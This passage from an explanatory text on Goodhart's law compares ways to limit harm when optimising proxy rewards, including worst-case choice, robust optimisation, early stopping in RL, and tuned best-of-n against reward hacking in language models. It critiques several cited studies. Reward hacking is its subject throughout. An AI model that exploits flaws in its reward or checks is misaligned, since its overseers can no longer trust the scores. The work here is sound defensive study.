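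This calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, as the theorem on averaged reward models did. Suppose one bad plan in a million has a flaw that every check misses. Then about 10¹⁴ of the 10²⁰ plans pass, however many checks there are. Kohli's nine judges failed together on one item in 20, before anyone had searched for such items. So the reply is a good argument for adding a check that fails for different reasons, but a weak one for adding another model of the same kind.

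The risk of choosing a bad plan also depends on how the chooser uses the checks. Suppose that for every bad plan that passes all the checks, a thousand good plans pass too. A chooser who picks at random from the plans that pass gets a bad one about 0.1 percent of the time. One who picks the plan with the highest score may get a bad one every time, because the flaw that gets a bad plan past the checks can also give it the best score, as it does for W. Turner's objection is therefore much stronger against maximising the combined score than against using the checks as a filter on plans from a trusted source.

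Turner does not object to planning itself, but he distinguishes an agent that seeks high ratings from one that wants what the ratings are about. A planner who wanted residents to flourish would have no reason to look for gaps in the survey, and if she came across W she would ask why closing the hostels had made everyone healthier. Critics reply that she still has to compare plans by some estimate of how well residents would do, and that a wide enough search would find the errors in that estimate. Turner's side answers that she would at least want to avoid those errors, whereas the agent that seeks ratings would want to find them. But wanting to avoid errors helps only if she can recognise some of them, and a planner who had seen only the survey averages could not have recognised W.

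## What caution costs and how much of it is needed

A cautious rule can make a council give up its best plan. Among the four original plans, which do not include W, worst-case choice selects Y. Assume that one of the three measures is the true value. If it is income, the council loses 22 points by choosing Y over X, because X is worth 30 and Y only 8. If it is satisfaction, the council gains 10 points by choosing Y, and if it is health, it gains 6.

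### When the riskier plan is the better bet

Let p be the council's credence in income, with the rest split evenly between satisfaction and health. The expected gain from choosing X instead of Y is

22p − 8(1 − p) = 30p − 8,

since 8 is the average of 10 and 6. X is therefore the better bet once p exceeds 8/30, or about 0.27. The threshold is 0.31 if the rest of the credence goes to satisfaction alone, and 0.21 if it goes to health alone. With equal credences, Y costs the council two points of expected value. At p = 0.5 it costs seven, and at p = 0.1 it saves five.

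A council that trusts its scores and thinks income has an even chance of being right therefore needs a reason to pick Y. One possible reason is that losses matter more than gains. Compared with the status quo, X gains 25 points, loses 1 or loses 3, depending on which measure is right, while Y gains 3, 9 or 3. If the council thinks the three measures are equally likely to be right, Y is better when it gives a lost point more than 2.5 times the weight of a gained point. The council can build this weighting into the scores and still maximise expected value.

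Irreversibility is another reason for caution. Suppose X requires demolition that nobody can undo, whereas the council can replace Y at any time. The council plans for ten years, and after the first year it has a probability q of learning which measure is right. Starting with X brings an expected 12 points a year, or 120 in total. Starting with Y brings 10 points in the first year. In each of the other nine years, the council expects 17.3 points if it has learned which measure is right and 12 if it has not, because it can still switch to X. The expected total is about 118 + 48q, so Y is the better start if q is above about 4 percent. If the council could also undo X, X would be the better start, because it brings two more points in the first year and the council could still switch to Y.

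The council may also doubt its scores and credences. With equal credences, X beats Y only if its true income score is above 24. Its estimated score is 30, but because that score stood out in a wide search, it could easily be six points too high. If the council can say only that p lies between 0.1 and 0.5, the lowest expected value in that range is 5.7 for X and 9.5 for Y.

Caution doesn't always reduce the true reward. In Yu and colleagues' simplified case, the penalty applies only to features that don't affect that reward.

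### The price of a guarantee

The correlation bound from the discussion of worst-case choice shows what a guarantee costs. It says that if proxy and true value have correlation r under the reference policy, a new policy gains at least

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

in standard deviations of true value, where g is the proxy gain and χ² measures the departure from the reference policy.

Suppose that r is 0.9, the proxy is normally distributed, and the new policy picks at random from the top fraction f of the reference policy's options. It picks each of these 1/f times as often as before and never picks the others. The average squared ratio is f × (1/f)² = 1/f, so χ² is 1/f − 1. For the top hundredth, χ² is 99 and g is 2.67, which gives

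0.9 × 2.67 − 0.436 × √(99 − 7.10) = 2.40 − 4.18 = −1.78.

| Options kept | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed gain | Gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Top fifth | 4 | 1.40 | 0.64 | 1.26 |
| Top tenth | 9 | 1.75 | 0.52 | 1.58 |
| Top hundredth | 99 | 2.67 | −1.78 | 2.40 |

The guaranteed gain peaks at about the top fifth and falls to zero at about the top 4 percent. If proxy and true value are jointly normal, the real gain keeps rising as selection narrows. In that case, a chooser who stops at the top fifth to maximize the guaranteed gain gets 1.26 instead of 2.40.

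A correlation of 0.9 allows a gap as large as 4.18 at the top hundredth, but only if the part of the true value that the proxy doesn't track averages 9.6 standard deviations below its mean among the selected options. That hundredth would then account for at least 92 percent of this part's variance, and the proxy would be nearly perfect everywhere else. This pattern would be strange if the errors came from a clerk's typing, but less strange if they came from a survey that fails only on extreme plans.

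Checking a few options from the selected range can narrow the gap. If the council could find the true value of ten options from the top 1 percent, it could usually tell whether the average there was 2.40 or −1.78. Ten options chosen at random would have a 90 percent chance of including none from that range.

Without such checks, keeping the top hundredth guarantees a gain only if the correlation r is above 0.963, and keeping the top thousandth only if r is above 0.994. If r is below 0.60, no top fraction is guaranteed to give a gain.

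A gradual rule does better than a cut-off. Suppose the policy weights each option in proportion to how far its proxy score exceeds a level a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean, and gives no weight to options below that level. Its gain in the jointly normal case is 1.26, the same as for the top fifth, but its guaranteed gain is 0.81 instead of 0.64, which is close to the highest guarantee possible here. Some of the apparent loss from caution therefore comes from using a crude rule.

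### Limiting how much goes wrong at once

Worst-case choice is especially expensive when a plan's value depends on many uncertain quantities, because the rule assumes that all of them turn out badly together. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim let the chooser set a number Γ, and protect the plan against any Γ of the n quantities taking their worst values at once. Γ = 0 ignores the uncertainty, and Γ = n is the full worst case. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability that the protection fails is at most

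e^(−Γ²/(2n)).

For example, suppose a plan consists of 25 projects, each of which should gain 4 points but could gain from 2 to 6. The expected total is 100 and the worst case is 50. Setting Γ = 10 means assuming that ten projects each fall short by 2 points, which leaves 80. By the formula, the chance of a total below 80 is at most 13.5 percent. A sharper bound that Bertsimas and Sim also prove lowers this limit to 3.8 percent.

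Their own example is a packing problem. A chooser picks from 200 items to get the highest total value within a weight limit of 4,000, but each item's weight may be off by up to 10 percent. The best selection is worth 5,592 if the chooser ignores the uncertainty and 5,283 with full protection, a reduction of 5.5 percent. At Γ = 36.8 it is worth 5,506. The chooser thus gives up 1.5 percent of the value to keep the chance of exceeding the limit below 0.6 percent. (The fraction means that 36 weights take their worst values and another moves 80 percent of the way.)

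This works because independent errors partly cancel. To keep the simple bound at 1 percent, the chooser has to protect against about 15 bad quantities out of 25, 43 out of 200, or 303 out of 10,000. But if a faulty scale understates every weight by 10 percent, protection against 37 errors is not enough. The method also does little for the choice between income, satisfaction and health, because there are only three measures and their errors are not independent.

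### When to stop optimising

Developers who train an agent on a proxy can also limit the damage by stopping early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to derive a rule for when to stop. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of frequencies, and the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. The angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward is θ, ignoring differences that cannot affect how policies rank.

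Training first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is below 90 degrees. When it reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and slide along it, and the path then bends further from the proxy's direction at each new face. Let a be the angle between the current direction of travel and the proxy's. The true reward's direction may lie up to θ further away, so the true reward may fall once a + θ exceeds 90 degrees. This is the same condition as cos a < sin θ. Since cos a determines how fast the proxy reward rises, the developer can check it without knowing the true reward, and should stop when

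proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector.

If cos θ is 0.9, then sin θ is 0.44, so the developer stops when a step raises the proxy by less than 44 percent of what an equally long step straight in the proxy's direction would. The correlation bound contains the same factor, because √(1 − r²) is also 0.44 at r = 0.9. If the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps falling during training, no other point on the training path has a higher worst-case true reward than the stopping point.

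Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated problems, including grids in which an agent has to reach a corner. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it stops as soon as *any* candidate for the true reward would start to fall, even though most of the others would still rise. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

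The developer still has to supply θ. Overestimating it only sacrifices reward, but underestimating it can remove the protection altogether. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or, where available, from expert judgements of the true reward.

They also derive the policy with the best worst case among all policies, not just those on the training path. It maximises movement in the proxy's direction minus tan θ times movement at right angles to it. Liu and colleagues' later formula for correlated proxies has the same form, with √(1 − r²)/r in place of tan θ. This multiplier is 0.48 at r = 0.9, 3.2 at r = 0.3 and about 10 at r = 0.1, so a developer who is unsure of r will be very unsure how strong to make the penalty.

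### Tuning with known true values

A developer who knows the true value of some options can measure how much selection helps. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, do this for methods that select among a language model's finished answers. The true reward falls when selection is stronger than what they call the *hacking threshold*. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates this threshold from answers that have both a proxy score and a true reward.

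Suppose an answer's true value equals its percentile by proxy score, written as a number from 0 to 1, except that the top 5 percent are worthless. The average true value under best-of-n is then

n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n + 1).

This is 0.45 for a single candidate and peaks at 0.62 for four, so a developer who knows the curve stops at four. From 14 candidates on, it is lower than for one, and at 100 it is 0.006.

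HedgeTune can also tune two softer methods. *Soft best-of-n* picks among n candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score), so a low λ makes the choice less dependent on the proxy. *Best-of-Poisson*, introduced by Khalaf and colleagues, draws a random number of candidates, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and keeps the best. Since μ need not be a whole number, the developer can adjust selection finely. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed, the result is also very close to the policy that training with a KL penalty would ideally produce, with a KL divergence from the reference policy at most 0.007 higher than that policy's at the same average proxy score.

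True reward can change direction more than once as selection strengthens, which makes tuning much harder than it would be with a single turning point. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that rules this out for any bounded true reward, but it has counterexamples. Suppose an answer is correct if its proxy score lies between the 75th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n then picks a correct answer 24 percent of the time with one candidate, 85 percent with ten, 6 percent with 500 and nearly always with 100,000. For best-of-n, their claim does hold if an answer's true reward first rises and then falls as its proxy score increases, which is the usual picture of reward hacking.

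The larger limitation is the data on true values. School mathematics problems have answer keys and programs have tests, but nobody has a list of city plans with their true values. Even where true values are available, the data must include enough of the high-scoring answers that selection picks. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates by proxy score mostly depends on answers in the top thousandth, and a random sample of 1,000 answers contains only one of these on average.

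### Borrowed settings

Without true values, a chooser can set the amount of caution by choosing a significance level, as is conventional in statistics. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version of best-of-n that ranks answers by a lower confidence bound on their reward, with an adjustable significance level α. If the estimates are normally distributed, a level of 5 percent means subtracting 1.64 standard errors from each estimate, and 1 percent means subtracting 2.33.

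The right level of caution depends on how many candidates the chooser compares. If each of 1,000 lower bounds has a 5 percent chance of being too high, about 50 will be. To be 95 percent confident in all 1,000 at once, the chooser can subtract 3.89 standard errors from each estimate. Standard errors cover only the uncertainty from limited data, not mistakes that the raters share.

In Hahami and colleagues' formula, the variance penalty depends on the KL coefficient β. Halving β, which lets the policy move further from the reference, doubles the penalty for disagreement. It is sensible for caution to grow with selection pressure in this way, but the developer still has to justify the choice of β.

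### Searching for the right correlation

Liu and colleagues say they have no principled method for choosing r. They chose it by worst-case return, which gave 0.3 for traffic, 0.4 for the tomato and language-model tasks, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for diabetes. For four of these tasks, the table shows the true reward that their max-min method achieved at five of the nine values of r they tried.

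| Task | Reference policy | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −1,428 | −750 | −733 | −1,399 | −1,337 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 0.13 | 7.68 | 8.24 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −18.48 | −19.27 | −19.21 | −11.01 | −11.05 |
| Diabetes | −79,700 | −169,300 | −118,300 | −113,500 | −51,700 | −48,200 |

None of the nine values of r produced a policy that beat the reference policy in all four tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate r when nothing is known about it, because values of 0.3 to 0.4 produced robust policies in the traffic and tomato tasks. In the pandemic and diabetes tasks, the same values produced policies clearly worse than the reference.

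Liu and colleagues' selection criterion is also flawed, because it scores each policy against the set of rewards for the r used in that policy's own training. Assuming a higher r, and so a better proxy, improves the worst-case score of any policy with a positive proxy gain, even if the policy itself is unchanged. Scoring all the policies at the same r would be fairer. When they did this for the tomato task at r = 0.9, the policy trained at 0.4 had a worst case of −0.05 and the one trained at 0.9 had −5.49. This is further evidence that training did not find the maximin policies.

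The criterion does not fully explain the choice for the tomato task either. The policy trained at r = 0.2 had a better worst case (−0.72) than the one trained at 0.4 (−1.37). But these figures leave out situations that the reference policy never encountered, and the policy trained at 0.4 spent far less time in those situations.

### When more caution does harm

In all four tasks, the most cautious setting, r = 0.1, did worse than the reference policy, although a very heavy penalty should at worst bring no improvement. This may be because the penalty depends on a network's estimate of how far the policy has departed from the reference, and a heavier penalty magnifies errors in that estimate.

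Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report a case in which caution at one stage of training was followed by more reward hacking at the next. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on a fixed set of human comparisons, using values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38 for β, a coefficient that keeps the model close to its starting point. They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the proxy and the share of correct answers as the true value.

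Their damage measure divides the proxy and the true value by their starting levels, then adds up the gap between them during the second stage of training, counting only the periods when the proxy is ahead. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, so the most conservative first stage led to the most damage. Sahoo and colleagues propose that conservative training narrows the range of answers a model gives, that the narrower model then produces answers on which the reward models disagree, and that further training exploits this disagreement.

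The study is too small to establish this. It has three settings, and the results table gives no error bars or repeated runs. Three numbers fall into a given order by chance one time in six, although the paper reports a p-value below 0.05. Sahoo and colleagues also recommend keeping β below about 1.08, which they calculate by fitting a curve with three parameters to three points. As they acknowledge, such a curve would fit any three points exactly.

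The measurements barely support the proposed mechanism. Entropy, which measures how varied the model's output is, was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings after the first stage. During the second stage it rose slightly in the most conservative version. That version's answers were closer to the reward models' training data than the others' were. Scores from different reward models did vary more on its answers, with an average standard deviation of 2.09 compared with 1.80 for the least conservative version. The paper claims to prove that a higher β reduces entropy, but the derivation in its appendix ends with entropy rising or staying the same.

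The damage measure is fragile too. The difference was negative for most of training, so the true value was ahead of the proxy relative to where each started. In the least conservative version, the difference fell as low as −3 million. That would happen if the first batch contained no correct answers, because the formula would then divide by a constant of about 0.0000001. Any later batch with a correct answer would count as having no damage, which could explain why this version had the lowest total. The second stage also used a penalty that grew with β, so the three versions differed in both stages.

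The city example gives a stronger reason to doubt that more caution is always safer. When the council chose by a lower confidence bound, raising k from 1 to 2 changed its choice from Y to Z, which is no better than Y on any measure.

### The rules compared

The table summarises the four families of rules. If all the proxies share an error, no setting that works only on their scores corrects it.

| Rule | What it assumes | What it protects against | What it gives up | Setting for caution |
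|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | A common unit, sensible credences and errors that differ between proxies | Separate random errors in each proxy | Protection when one very high score outweighs several low ones | The credences, or a prior that lowers extreme scores |
| Worst-case choice | A set of hypotheses that contains the true value, and a common zero point | Every error that the set allows for, however unlikely | Large gains that a single hypothesis disputes | The size of the set, through the list of hypotheses, r, θ or Γ |
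| Penalty for disagreement | Proxies that disagree more where they are wrong, and a common unit | Options that only some of the proxies overrate | Good options that one proxy rates unusually highly | The multiplier k or λ, the adversary's price β, or a significance level α |
| Choosing only where the proxies agree, or within a limit | A reliable boundary and an acceptable default or baseline | Options outside the boundary, however high they score | Every good option outside the boundary | The permitted spread d, the fraction q or the distance from the baseline |
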